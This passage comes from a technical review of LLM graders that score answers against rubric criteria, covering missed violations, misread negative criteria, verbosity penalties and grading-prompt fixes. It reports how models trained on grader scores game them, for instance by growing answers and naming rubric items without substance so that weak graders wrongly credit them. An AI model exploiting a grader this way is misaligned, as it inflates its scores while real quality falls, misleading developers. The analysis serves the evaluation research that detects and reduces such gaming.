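Peng and colleagues, who compared graders' verdicts with human labels, describe cases where the grader clearly missed a violation. One criterion required all the information in a research report to fall between 2019 and 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked it as met because the report as a whole was presented as covering that period, and missed older or borderline evidence inside. It made this mistake even though it was the most accurate of the 18 graders tested on criteria about numbers and dates. In another case, a coding agent was supposed to combine similar software tests into one reusable test. GPT-5.4 recognized that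 the agent had done this for some tests but ignored the repetitive ones that remained.

Both graders saw that part of the response complied and inferred that all of it did, in effect treating an absence criterion as a presence criterion. The grading prompt may encourage this. For research reports, it has graders judge whether the response "adequately covers" the criterion, which suits a required fact but not a prohibition. The human annotators were instead warned not to assume compliance just because they did not immediately see a violation.

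These cases illustrate how a violation can be missed, but they do not show that this happens more often in longer texts. The best evidence for that comes from models searching documents for errors without a rubric. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), five models searched scientific papers for known errors, once with the full paper and once with only the page containing the error. With the single page, the share of errors found rose by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.5 points for o3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick improved by about two points, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B did not improve. The comparison used only 36 errors, so Gemini's gain amounts to finding about five more.

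*Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar decline with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which detected fewer inserted errors as documents grew, especially beyond 5,000 characters. An error's position may also matter. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models found errors near the end of financial documents most easily and errors in the middle least easily, so the advice to skip warfarin might be harder to notice in the middle of the answer than near its end.

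Searching for any error is harder than checking for a named one. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewing scientific manuscripts found only 12.1% of 145 verified errors with an ordinary prompt, and 22.2% when told to verify the content. A grader with criterion C should do much better, because the criterion names the error to look for, advice to stop warfarin. A broad criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" gives little more guidance than the prompts in that study.

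Nobody appears to have published how often graders miss penalised faults in answers of different lengths. Overall agreement with people cannot show this, because a grader that never deducts points is usually right when faults are rare. *MAM-AI* (2026), which tested graders on 6,853 physician-labelled HealthBench verdicts, reports agreement separately for met and unmet criteria, but not by answer length or by whether a criterion adds or deducts points.

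To measure how often a grader misses harmful content, an experimenter could insert one harmful sentence, such as advice to skip warfarin, at the beginning, middle or end of otherwise harmless answers of several lengths. The miss rate would be the share of these answers that the grader did not penalize. Grading the same answers without the sentence would show how often the grader deducts for a fault that isn't there.

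### Reading a negative criterion backwards

A grader can also detect a fault and still return the wrong verdict because it misinterprets "met". *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions, takes several precautions against this. Its 12,337 criteria carry between −10 and 10 points each, and the grader checks each one separately. The prompt includes two worked examples of negative criteria and a long explanation of them, and it ends by stating whether the current criterion is negative.

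The explanation addresses two ways a grader can get the direction wrong. A grader may judge whether the answer is good instead of whether it matches the described fault. It may also be misled by a negative criterion that mentions good behaviour for contrast. For example, criterion C might have been worded, "Suggests stopping warfarin instead of telling the patient to ask a doctor first." A careful answer that tells the patient to ask a doctor matches the second half of that sentence, so a confused grader could deduct points for it.

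Reversed verdicts hurt harmless answers and help faulty ones, so they blunt the penalty for length. Let φ be the share of answers that commit the fault and *k* the share of verdicts that the grader reverses. Then

$$P(\text{deduction}) = \varphi(1-k) + (1-\varphi)k = k + \varphi(1-2k)$$

Suppose the fault appears in 10% of short answers and 30% of long ones. A perfect grader deducts points from exactly those answers, a gap of 20 percentage points. A grader that reverses 10% of its verdicts deducts points from 18% of the short answers and 34% of the long ones, a gap of 16 points. Long answers gain relative to short ones even though the grader's error rate is the same for both.

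Strict instructions guard against false positives on rewarded criteria, but they also make missed faults more likely on penalty criteria. Chen and colleagues tell the grader in their prompt to answer "not met" if a match is too general or requires several steps of inference, or if any part of the criterion is missing. An answer might say, "Some people take a short break from their tablets when they need a stronger painkiller." This implies that the patient could stop warfarin, but a grader following the strict rule could decide that the answer never suggests stopping it.

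Compound penalty criteria have the same problem. One in the legal benchmark deducts 8 points if an answer treats a series of payments as an agreed loan without questioning that view or giving counterarguments. An answer can keep the mistaken analysis and avoid the deduction by adding a sentence of doubt, which makes it longer.

Grading prompts commonly include warnings about direction. The HealthBench grading prompt reproduced in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has one, and so does the prompt in *RubricHub* (2026), the source of the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used. These warnings show that the designers expected confusion, but not how often it occurs. Chen and colleagues found that their grader agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of verdicts, but they did not report agreement separately for positive and negative criteria.

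Some systems reduce the risk by simplifying the grader's question. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* uses a separate prompt for pitfalls, where the grader marks only whether the pitfall is present and code converts the answer into credit. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar conversion when they track which criteria a model has mastered, replacing a verdict *z* with 1 − *z* whenever the weight is negative. *V-Rubrics* words every pitfall as something to avoid, so that "met" is always good, but the grader still has to find the fault.

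### Verbosity as a fault

A rubric can also penalise excess length directly, with a criterion such as "Is overly verbose". This covers material that other criteria ignore, such as repeated warnings or an unrequested paragraph on sleep, but it doesn't distinguish harmless excess from dangerous excess. The warfarin answer would lose no more points for a false assurance about St John's wort than for an accurate but irrelevant paragraph, and a concise answer with the same false assurance would lose none under this criterion.

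The penalty is also fixed, so once the grader decides that an answer is too long, further padding doesn't lower the score. Suppose the warfarin rubric includes a verbosity criterion worth −2 points. A rambling answer that eventually gives the paracetamol dose earns (9 − 2)/9, or 78%, compared with 56% for the short answer that omits the dose. The model can still raise its score by writing everything it can think of, as long as the extra text meets at least one criterion worth more than 2 points.

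Rubric authors often set such penalties low. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, uses weights from −3 to +3 and deducts 1 point for faults such as an unhelpful tangent. A minor "nice-to-have" detail earns 1 point, so a tangent that includes one leaves the score unchanged.

Graders can recognise extreme verbosity. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the three panel models rated conciseness without a rubric, and each scored the trained model's answers roughly three points lower than the original model's on a seven-point scale. But the trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, and the grader saw both versions side by side. With a penalty criterion, the grader usually judges one answer alone and isn't told how long is too long.

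Human ratings suggest that such judgements are difficult. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three inexpensive models on replies from HelpSteer2, a data set in which people rated several qualities, including verbosity, on a scale. The models matched 39% to 55% of the human ratings, whereas always choosing a fixed level would have matched 60%. These figures combine verbosity with the other qualities, so verbosity alone may be easier or harder to grade.

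Graders can also misread the direction of a verbosity scale. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a model rated answers on a scale where 0 meant uselessly long and high scores meant concise. Its explanation for its mistakes was that it had treated "verbose" as a high score and rewarded the long answers. A model's explanation of its errors is weak evidence about their cause, but such a reversal would turn a penalty for length into a bonus.

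The grading prompts give little help with borderline cases. Those from *RubricHub*, Mahmoud and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all use verbosity as an example of a negative criterion. In each, the example answer is concise and the correct verdict is "not met", so none includes an answer long enough to lose the points.

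## What happens when models are trained on criterion scores

A grader's slight bias toward long answers matters more when developers train a model on the grader's scores, because training shifts the model toward answers that earn more points. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for cases where training raises the reward without improving what the reward should measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking.

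### How a rubric score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Many studies of rubric rewards use an algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers (16 in Mahmoud and colleagues), and the grader checks each one against the rubric. An answer's *advantage* is the distance of its reward *R*ᵢ from the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

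$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in scores into a strong training signal. Suppose 16 answers have the same content, but the eight longer ones score 42% and the eight shorter ones 40%. The advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 60% and 40%. Real answers also differ in content, which makes length a smaller part of the signal. But the content that helps changes from prompt to prompt, while extra length may help a little on nearly all of them, so its effect accumulates. Each update also makes the typical answer longer, so the next comparison is among longer answers.

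A false positive that every answer in the group receives has no effect on training, because it raises each answer's score and the group average by the same amount. Only errors that occur on some answers and not others affect training. A grader with a modest error rate can therefore be easy to exploit if the model can learn what kind of text triggers the errors.

### Growth in length and in wrong credits

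Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct twice in medicine and twice in science, using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) for one run in each field and a strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) for the other. Answers grew longer in all four runs. In the medicine run with the strong grader, the average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

To measure how much of the new credit was undeserved, the researchers compared versions of the model saved 25 training steps apart. A criterion is *newly credited* if the training grader marks it as met in the later version's answer but not in the earlier one's. The *wrongly credited share* is the fraction of this new credit, by rubric weight, that all three reference panel members reject. For example, if the newly credited criteria are worth 100 points and all three members reject criteria worth 39 points, the share is 39%.

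| Field | Training grader | Growth in answer length | Wrongly credited share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 4.1 times | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 2.8 times | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 2.4 times | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 1.6 times | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak grader on larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

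If the untrained model met about 29% of the medical criteria, the error rates measured before training imply that about 16% of the strong grader's "met" verdicts were wrong, and about 32% of the weak grader's. Compared with these rates, the strong grader's new credits during training were hardly less reliable, while the weak grader's were wrong about twice as often by the end. The comparison is rough because the earlier rates used the panel's majority vote, while the training figures require all three members to reject a criterion.

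The share of newly credited criteria that are wrong can rise even if the grader has not become more lenient toward longer text. Suppose the grader newly credits 60 criteria correctly and 40 wrongly in one interval, then 20 correctly and 40 wrongly in a later one. The number of mistakes stays the same, but the wrong share rises from 40% to 67% because the model has run out of easy improvements.

The share of new credits that were wrong also did not track growth in length across the four runs. Answers grew more in medicine with the strong grader than in science with the weak one, yet a far smaller share of the new credits was wrong. Answers can therefore grow much longer while most of the new credits are correct.

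Training with the weak grader still produced some real improvement. The share of medical rubric weight that the answers earned, based on the panel's unanimous verdicts, rose from 25% to a peak of 38%, then fell to 36%. Scores on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. Training with the strong grader brought HealthBench scores to 31.9% at step 350, and they were still 31.6% at step 450. Each condition had only one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference between graders.

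Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence with newer models in *Rubric Dropout*. The two teams overlap, so this is not a fully independent replication. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded answers to difficult, held-out HealthBench questions. For an 8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. Late in training, about 40% of all criteria were credited by GPT-4o-mini but not by Claude.

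Yang and colleagues point out that a grader that is always too generous by the same amount would shift its whole curve upward, but could not make the other grader's curve fall. The effect of a constant preference for length, however, grows as answers get longer, so it could raise GPT-4o-mini's score throughout training without any change in the grader's behaviour.

They tried to fix this by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion was rewarded every time. Leaving out about half raised Claude's average late score from 28.2% to 30.1%, but reduced the disputed credits only from 40.4% to 37.2% of criteria.

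### Better with the rubric, worse without it

To test whether the rubric was one-sided, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the original and trained models. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it.

The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric.

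| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Grader error alone cannot explain this reversal, because the same strong models produced both sets of preferences. The trained answers contained more of what the rubric listed, but they also became worse in ways the rubric mostly did not cover.

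The judging instructions, however, favored concise answers. They made conciseness one of the rated qualities, directed the models to pay special attention to false claims, and required a long list with several errors to score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but a prompt that put more weight on thoroughness might have produced a smaller reversal.

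The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench questions, where the trained model's answers were only 1.7 times as long as the original's and their overall rating fell by 0.24 points. Among the 718 questions where both methods picked a winner, the trained model won 68% when graded with the rubric, and the original won 57% when graded without it.

Grader error also affected overall quality. In medicine, the rating given without the rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. If these single runs are representative, a better grader prevents more than half of the decline but not all of it.

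Judgments made without a rubric depend heavily on which model makes them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B on rubric scores in four fields. Two models that saw no rubric then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives the original model's share of wins, excluding ties and pairs where the order of the answers changed the choice.

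| Field | Original won, according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Original won, according to GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The two models reached opposite conclusions about the same science answers. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek apparently judged the extra content to be worth the length. Preferences given without a rubric can show that a rubric has missed something, but they are not a fixed measure of quality. The medical result is firmer because both models favoured the original.

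### Testing whether length is the cause

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline in medicine to the way rubric points are added together, and calls length "the vehicle, not the cause". With a weighted sum, an answer that misses an important decision can make up the points with easy extras. After training, the model answered one user's message, "My baby has a fever", with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physician-written criteria for the case.

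The researchers measured two scores on HealthBench, both graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first was the ordinary score on criteria written for each conversation. The second, which they call appropriateness, was the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The training data included neither set of criteria.

The researchers then tried several changes to the reward. The *length-matched* variant kept the weighted sum but halved the maximum answer length during training, from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens. Other variants penalized drift from the original model or judged criteria together instead of separately.

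| Training reward | Mean length (characters) | HealthBench score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, length-matched | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, strong penalty for drift | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |
| Same criteria, judged in groups | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups | 9,800 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
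| Rewritten groups, moderate penalty for drift | 4,900 | 30.5 | 48.0 |

The length-matched answers were 42% shorter, but appropriateness barely changed. Judging the criteria in groups raised appropriateness by about nine points, even though the answers were still more than three times as long as the original model's. Length alone therefore cannot explain the decline. These figures are averages over three training runs.

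The evidence does not entirely rule out length as a cause. At 6,800 characters, the length-matched answers were still more than twice as long as the original ones. The harm from length might begin somewhere between 3,000 and 6,800 characters and then level off, in which case cutting answers from 11,700 characters to 6,800 would not help. The two variants with answers under 5,000 characters both scored close to 50 on appropriateness. The researchers attribute this recovery under the weighted sum to the drift penalty stopping the model from learning, but the penalty also kept the answers short, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Some of the physician criteria also penalise verbosity directly, such as one for the feverish baby that requires the emergency referral not to be overly verbose.

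The researchers also had the models generate new answers under the same limit of 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged these in pairs without a rubric. The model trained on rewritten groups beat the one trained on the weighted sum in 83% of decided pairs in medicine and 79% in science. The answers could still differ in length, and the limit probably cut off many of them. The model trained on the weighted sum normally wrote more, so the limit may have removed more of its content.

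### Judging grouped criteria together

In the grouped reward, criteria that belong to the same part of the task earn their points only if the answer meets all of them. For example, an invented version of the warfarin rubric keeps criteria A (bleeding risk, +5) and B (paracetamol with a dose, +4), and adds two easy ones, for suggesting rest (+2) and suggesting water (+1). One answer warns about bleeding and suggests rest and water, but never gives the dose.

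| Reward | Correct score | Score if the grader wrongly credits B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 8/12 (67%) | 12/12 (100%) |
| A with B, rest with water | 3/12 (25%) | 12/12 (100%) |

With grouped criteria, an answer earns no credit for its medication advice until that advice is complete. But it can still earn the easy points for rest and water by including both, which may be why models trained on grouped criteria still wrote long answers.

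Grouping has mixed effects on false positives. If a grader wrongly accepts 15% of unmet criteria and its errors are independent, it accepts a group with one missing requirement 15% of the time and a group with two missing about 2%. But an error that completes a group adds more points. In the example, the false positive on B adds 75 points under grouping, compared with 33 under the weighted sum. A group is also a large compound criterion, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that accepting partly met compound criteria was the most common kind of wrong credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not report how accurately the grader judged groups.

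Each rewritten group also has a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Removing most of these clauses lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, so judging criteria together seems to matter more. Requiring a response to meet every criterion may not be essential either. When the grader read the whole list and gave one score from 1 to 10, appropriateness reached 36.7, almost the same as with the rewritten groups.

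A test before training helps explain the difference. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the reward changed. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, compared with 1.1 for a paraphrase. Deleting the answer's key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9. When the grader judged the same criteria in groups, naming an item lowered the reward by 0.3 points.

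The 7.3-point gain combines two effects. Some criteria require only that a response mention a topic, so responses that use the extra words to mention it earn the credit. Other criteria require more than a mention, but the grader may have given credit for one anyway. Nobody checked the individual verdicts, so the size of each effect is unknown.

### Length penalties inside the reward

A more direct remedy is to subtract points for length. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. Its reward combined the correctness and format of the final answer, a rubric score for the reasoning, and a term that falls as the reasoning gets longer:

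$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \gamma R_{\text{rubric}} + \delta\left(1-\frac{\text{length}}{L}\right)$$

Here *L* is a reference length, and γ and δ set the weights of the rubric and length terms. Without the length term, the reasoning grew and never reached a stable length. When only the outcome was rewarded, the reasoning shrank to very little. The rubric score therefore pushed length upward, and the length penalty balanced it.

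Runaway length reduced accuracy only slightly. Removing the length penalty lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 77.2% on one benchmark, from 65.8% to 64.6% on a second and from 65.9% to 65.2% on a third. The first two have 1,000 questions each, so the drops are 8 and 12 questions. Too strong a penalty was about as harmful as no penalty. These results concern reasoning that precedes a short answer, where extra text may waste effort without misleading a reader.

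The length penalty in this formula discourages text that gets no credit, but a model can still raise its reward by adding a short passage that misleads the grader. With Yu and colleagues' weights (γ = 0.5, δ = 0.15) and an invented reference length of 1,000 tokens, credit for a criterion worth a tenth of the rubric adds 0.05 to the reward, and 333 extra tokens subtract about the same amount. A 200-token passage that gets this credit therefore raises the reward, whether it meets the criterion or only misleads the grader.

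A length penalty can also remove useful work. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), training on rubric scores raised a model's score on CL-bench, a benchmark of tasks that depend on supplied context, from 22.8 to 24.6. Adding a penalty for reasoning longer than 8,000 tokens reduced it to 20.9, below the starting score. The paper suggests that the shorter reasoning left out steps the tasks required.

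A length penalty may have little effect if its threshold is too high. All the rubric-trained models in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lost reward for answers over 4,096 tokens, yet the model trained on the weighted sum wrote answers four times as long as the original model's. Those answers averaged 11,700 characters, probably well below the threshold, so most could grow without losing reward.

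Rewarding focus worked better. When the researchers added one criterion that required answers to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2. The HealthBench score did not fall, and the average answer shortened only to 10,600 characters. However, the grader often applied this criterion badly. It marked 54% of the original model's answers as not meeting the criterion, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated about half of a sample of those verdicts as unwarranted.

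### What training reveals about false positives

Training a model on a grader's scores tests the grader severely, because it steers the model toward answers that the grader overrates. Error rates measured on the trained model's answers therefore do not carry over to ordinary answers. A model that has learned to trigger the grader's mistakes will trigger more of them than one that has not, even if both write answers of the same length.

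A large rise in disputed credits may not mean that the grader has become more lenient. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts on the physician criteria with those of Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training grader. Before training, Doubao-lite marked 27.5% of the criteria as met while DeepSeek marked the same criteria as unmet. After training with the weighted sum, this share was 44% to 46% in the three runs.

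But DeepSeek's appropriateness scores also suggest that the share of unmet criteria rose from about 46% before training to 74% after. Dividing the share of all criteria that Doubao-lite wrongly accepted by the share unmet gives an estimate of *f*, the proportion of unmet criteria it accepted, of about 60% both before and after. The answers had become four times as long without any clear change in the grader's leniency. It made more errors because more criteria were unmet.

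This estimate treats DeepSeek's verdicts as correct, although physicians often disagree with them, and it uses average scores instead of exact counts. The model was also not trained on the physician criteria, and it had more opportunity to learn what misleads a grader on the criteria it was trained on. Still, this is one of the few before-and-after comparisons of verdicts on single criteria, and it does not support the idea that length itself makes graders more lenient.

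A more controlled experiment could isolate the effect of length. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bonus to the reward whenever an answer has one chosen feature, and tracks the score without the bonus alongside it. Because the added bias is known exactly, the experiment can show how training exploits it. A bonus for length would show how quickly a bias of known size makes answers grow, but not how large that bias is in real graders.

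## Changing the grading prompt and the grader

Developers can try to prevent wrong verdicts by changing the grader's instructions, the criteria, the text it reads or the model that does the grading. These changes target grader error but cannot fix a one-sided rubric.

### Telling the grader to disregard length

The simplest correction is to change the grader's instructions. Liu and Wang (2026) do this in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* for ReVeR, a grading system built on a small model with 4 billion parameters. They tell the grader not to reward raw length, the number of examples or sections, confident wording or polish. Extra content may raise a score only if it is correct, relevant, non-redundant and useful for the criterion. The grader must also not penalise a short answer that strongly fulfils the criterion.

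Under these rules, adding the paracetamol dose should raise an answer's score, while adding a paragraph on sleep should leave it unchanged. But most of the wording applies to what Liu and Wang call *principles*, qualities such as clarity or coverage that the grader scores from 0 to 100. Criterion B, which requires an answer to recommend paracetamol and give a maximum daily dose, is closer to their *hard rules*, which the grader scores 0 or 1. For hard rules, the main protection is a separate instruction telling the grader to require every part of the rule and give no benefit of the doubt.

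Their scoring formula also limits how much extra text can raise a score. An answer gets one point for each hard rule it meets, plus its average principle score divided by 101. An answer that meets three hard rules and scores zero on every principle gets 3.00, while one that meets two and scores 100 on every principle gets 2.99. Elaboration that improves only the principle scores can therefore change which answer ranks higher only when both meet the same number of hard rules. In their tests, 41% to 42% of pairs tied in this way, and the better answer had the higher principle score in only 58% to 59% of those ties.

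Liu and Wang did not test the prompt with and without the length wording, so their results do not isolate the effect of that wording. Under the same grading protocol, their model picked the better answer 57.0% of the time on average before training and 68.1% after. The instructions alone therefore did not make a small model a good grader.

*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) takes a similar approach to scoring whole essays by sixth-grade students. Its prompt explicitly rules out length as a criterion, so a longer essay earns more only if the added text supplies more of the evidence described in the rubric. Likewise, an essay that only copies the source gets a special code, but students get credit for source details they work into their own stories.

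*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling the grader to penalise unnecessary length. This instruction is a mistake when the grader judges one criterion at a time. A rambling answer that warns about bleeding still meets criterion A, so marking it "not met" for rambling is a false negative. With ten criteria, the grader could apply the penalty ten times. A rubric author who wants to penalise verbosity can add one separate penalty criterion instead.

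No published test appears to compare verdicts on single criteria with and without a length instruction. The closest evidence is the pairwise padding test in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, where the choice of prompt clearly affected how often padding swayed small models.

### General prompting strategies

Soumik compared nine prompting and voting strategies for pairwise grading. None of them, as described, includes an instruction to ignore length, but the study shows how popular improvements affect a preference for length. One strategy requires step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. A combined strategy adds scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then repeats the comparison with the answers in reverse order. If the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie.

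The table gives the bias toward expanded answers, which should be zero, and the share of truncation pairs in which the grader chose the complete answer.

| Grader | Expansion bias: ordinary prompt | Step by step | Combined | Chose complete answer: ordinary prompt | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
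| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% | 96% | 96% |

The bias toward expanded answers, averaged over the five graders, rose from +0.18 with the ordinary prompt to +0.30 with step-by-step reasoning and +0.33 with the combined strategy. Accuracy on the truncation pairs stayed at 96% to 97%. Soumik suggests that elaborate prompts may lead graders to see the longer answer as more thorough. The combined prompt may encourage this by asking about completeness and depth, which expanded answers can appear to have.

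The only decrease was for Gemini 2.5 Pro under the combined strategy, and that grader also chose the complete answer in 22 of 25 truncation pairs instead of all 25. It may be starting to prefer short answers, or it may be declaring more ties, which pull the bias score toward zero and count as failures on the truncation pairs. On a separate set of 400 comparisons, the combined strategy raised this grader's share of ties from 3% to 16%.

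Reversing the order of the answers alone changed the length bias by at most 0.16, and Soumik found no strategy that reduced it in all the models. Yet the combined strategy raised agreement with human preferences from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer who checked only overall agreement would have adopted the combined strategy without noticing the stronger preference for length.

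### Requiring every part and a quotation

Rules about evidence are better suited to grading single criteria than general advice about length is. An all-parts rule lets the grader mark a compound criterion "met" only if the answer satisfies every part, which is meant to prevent credit for partly met criteria. A quotation rule requires the grader to copy the passage that meets the criterion before giving a verdict. This is meant to prevent credit for content the answer only implies, because the grader cannot copy a claim that the answer never states.

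Mahmoud and colleagues gave every grader the all-parts rule, but partly met compound criteria were still the most common source of wrong credit. The rule may have prevented many other errors, but they did not test a prompt without it.

One possible reason is that the grader had to judge a whole list of criteria in one call. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded each criterion separately on a set of medical answers, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. Judging many criteria at once therefore does not seem to be the main problem, although false positives and false negatives could have changed in opposite directions with little effect on agreement.

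Their prompt also required an explanation for each verdict, but not a quotation. When explaining a verdict, a grader can paraphrase the answer too favourably, for instance by turning "many people take paracetamol" into "the answer recommends paracetamol". A quotation leaves less room for this, and a simple program can check that the quoted words appear in the answer.

Quotations do not suit every criterion. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) assigns each item on an essay checklist its own type of evidence and evidence rule, and keeps both fixed during scoring. A single passage can show that an essay meets the item on using relevant evidence from the source, but not the item on keeping a focused flow throughout. Absence criteria have a related problem, because a grader can quote a violation but has nothing to quote when there is none. A grader that overlooked a violation would also report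 finding none.

Strict evidence rules can also reject content that an answer expresses in unexpected words. Let *f* again be the share of unmet criteria that the grader wrongly accepts, and *m* the share of met criteria that it misses. If two answers really meet shares *c*₁ and *c*₂ of equally weighted criteria, and the error rates are the same for both, the expected difference in their scores is

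$$(c_2-c_1)(1-m-f)$$

Suppose a quotation rule reduces *f* from 15% to 8% but raises *m* from 5% to 12%. Every answer's expected score falls by seven points, so the differences between expected scores stay the same. The grader is stricter but no better at telling good answers from bad ones. A test of any evidence rule therefore needs to measure both kinds of error.

### An illustrative prompt for criterion B

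The following prompt combines the all-parts rule, the quotation rule and a neutral instruction about length. It is an untested illustration.

> Decide whether the answer meets this criterion: "Recommends paracetamol and gives a maximum daily dose."
>
> 1. List each requirement in the criterion.
> 2. For each requirement, copy the exact words in the answer that satisfy it, or write "none". Words on the same topic do not count unless they state the required content.
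> 3. Return "met" only if you have a quotation for every requirement. Otherwise, return "not met".
>
> Do not reward or penalise the answer for its length.

Suppose four answers begin with the correct warning about bleeding, and the last three continue for two more paragraphs. The table shows the verdicts the prompt should produce and each answer's score under the original rubric of criteria A, B and C.

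| Relevant text after the warning | Quotation for the recommendation | Quotation for the maximum dose | Verdict on B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | Not met | 56% |
| "Many people take paracetamol for a headache." | None | None | Not met | 56% |
| "Take paracetamol instead, and stay within the recommended dose." | "Take paracetamol instead" | None | Not met | 56% |
| "Take paracetamol instead, up to four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours." | "Take paracetamol instead" | "up to four 500 mg tablets in 24 hours" | Met | 100% |

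A grader that accepts a mention of paracetamol alone would give the second and third answers 100%. With this prompt, the grader has to check for the dose separately and should find none. The fourth answer still gets full marks, so the prompt does not lower the score for length that adds required content.

The third answer is the hardest case, because the grader might copy "stay within the recommended dose" as the maximum. The instruction about words on the same topic should prevent that. If it doesn't, a reviewer can see the mistake at once, since the quotation contains no amount.

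The sentence about length probably matters least, because a grader with no preference for long answers can still give the second answer false credit by misreading one sentence.

Criterion C, which penalises advice to stop warfarin, needs a different second step, because a response that only hints at this advice would go unpenalised if the step required an explicit statement.

### Splitting compound criteria

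If the rubric's author splits criterion B into a recommendation and a dose, the grader can no longer credit both after finding only one. A mistake also inflates the score less. If each half is worth 2 points, wrongly crediting the dose adds 2 points instead of 4.

The drawback of splitting is that a recommendation without a limit now earns half the points, though the criterion's author may have considered that advice incomplete. Splitting also does not remove every error, since Peng and colleagues found that graders credited partial evidence even when the criteria were not compound.

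Separate checks can make a grader much stricter. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge 160 responses that were based on source documents. Human annotators had found half of the responses faithful to the sources and half not. A response passed only if it passed every check.

| Checks | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught |
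|---|---|---|
| None (free judgment) | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% |

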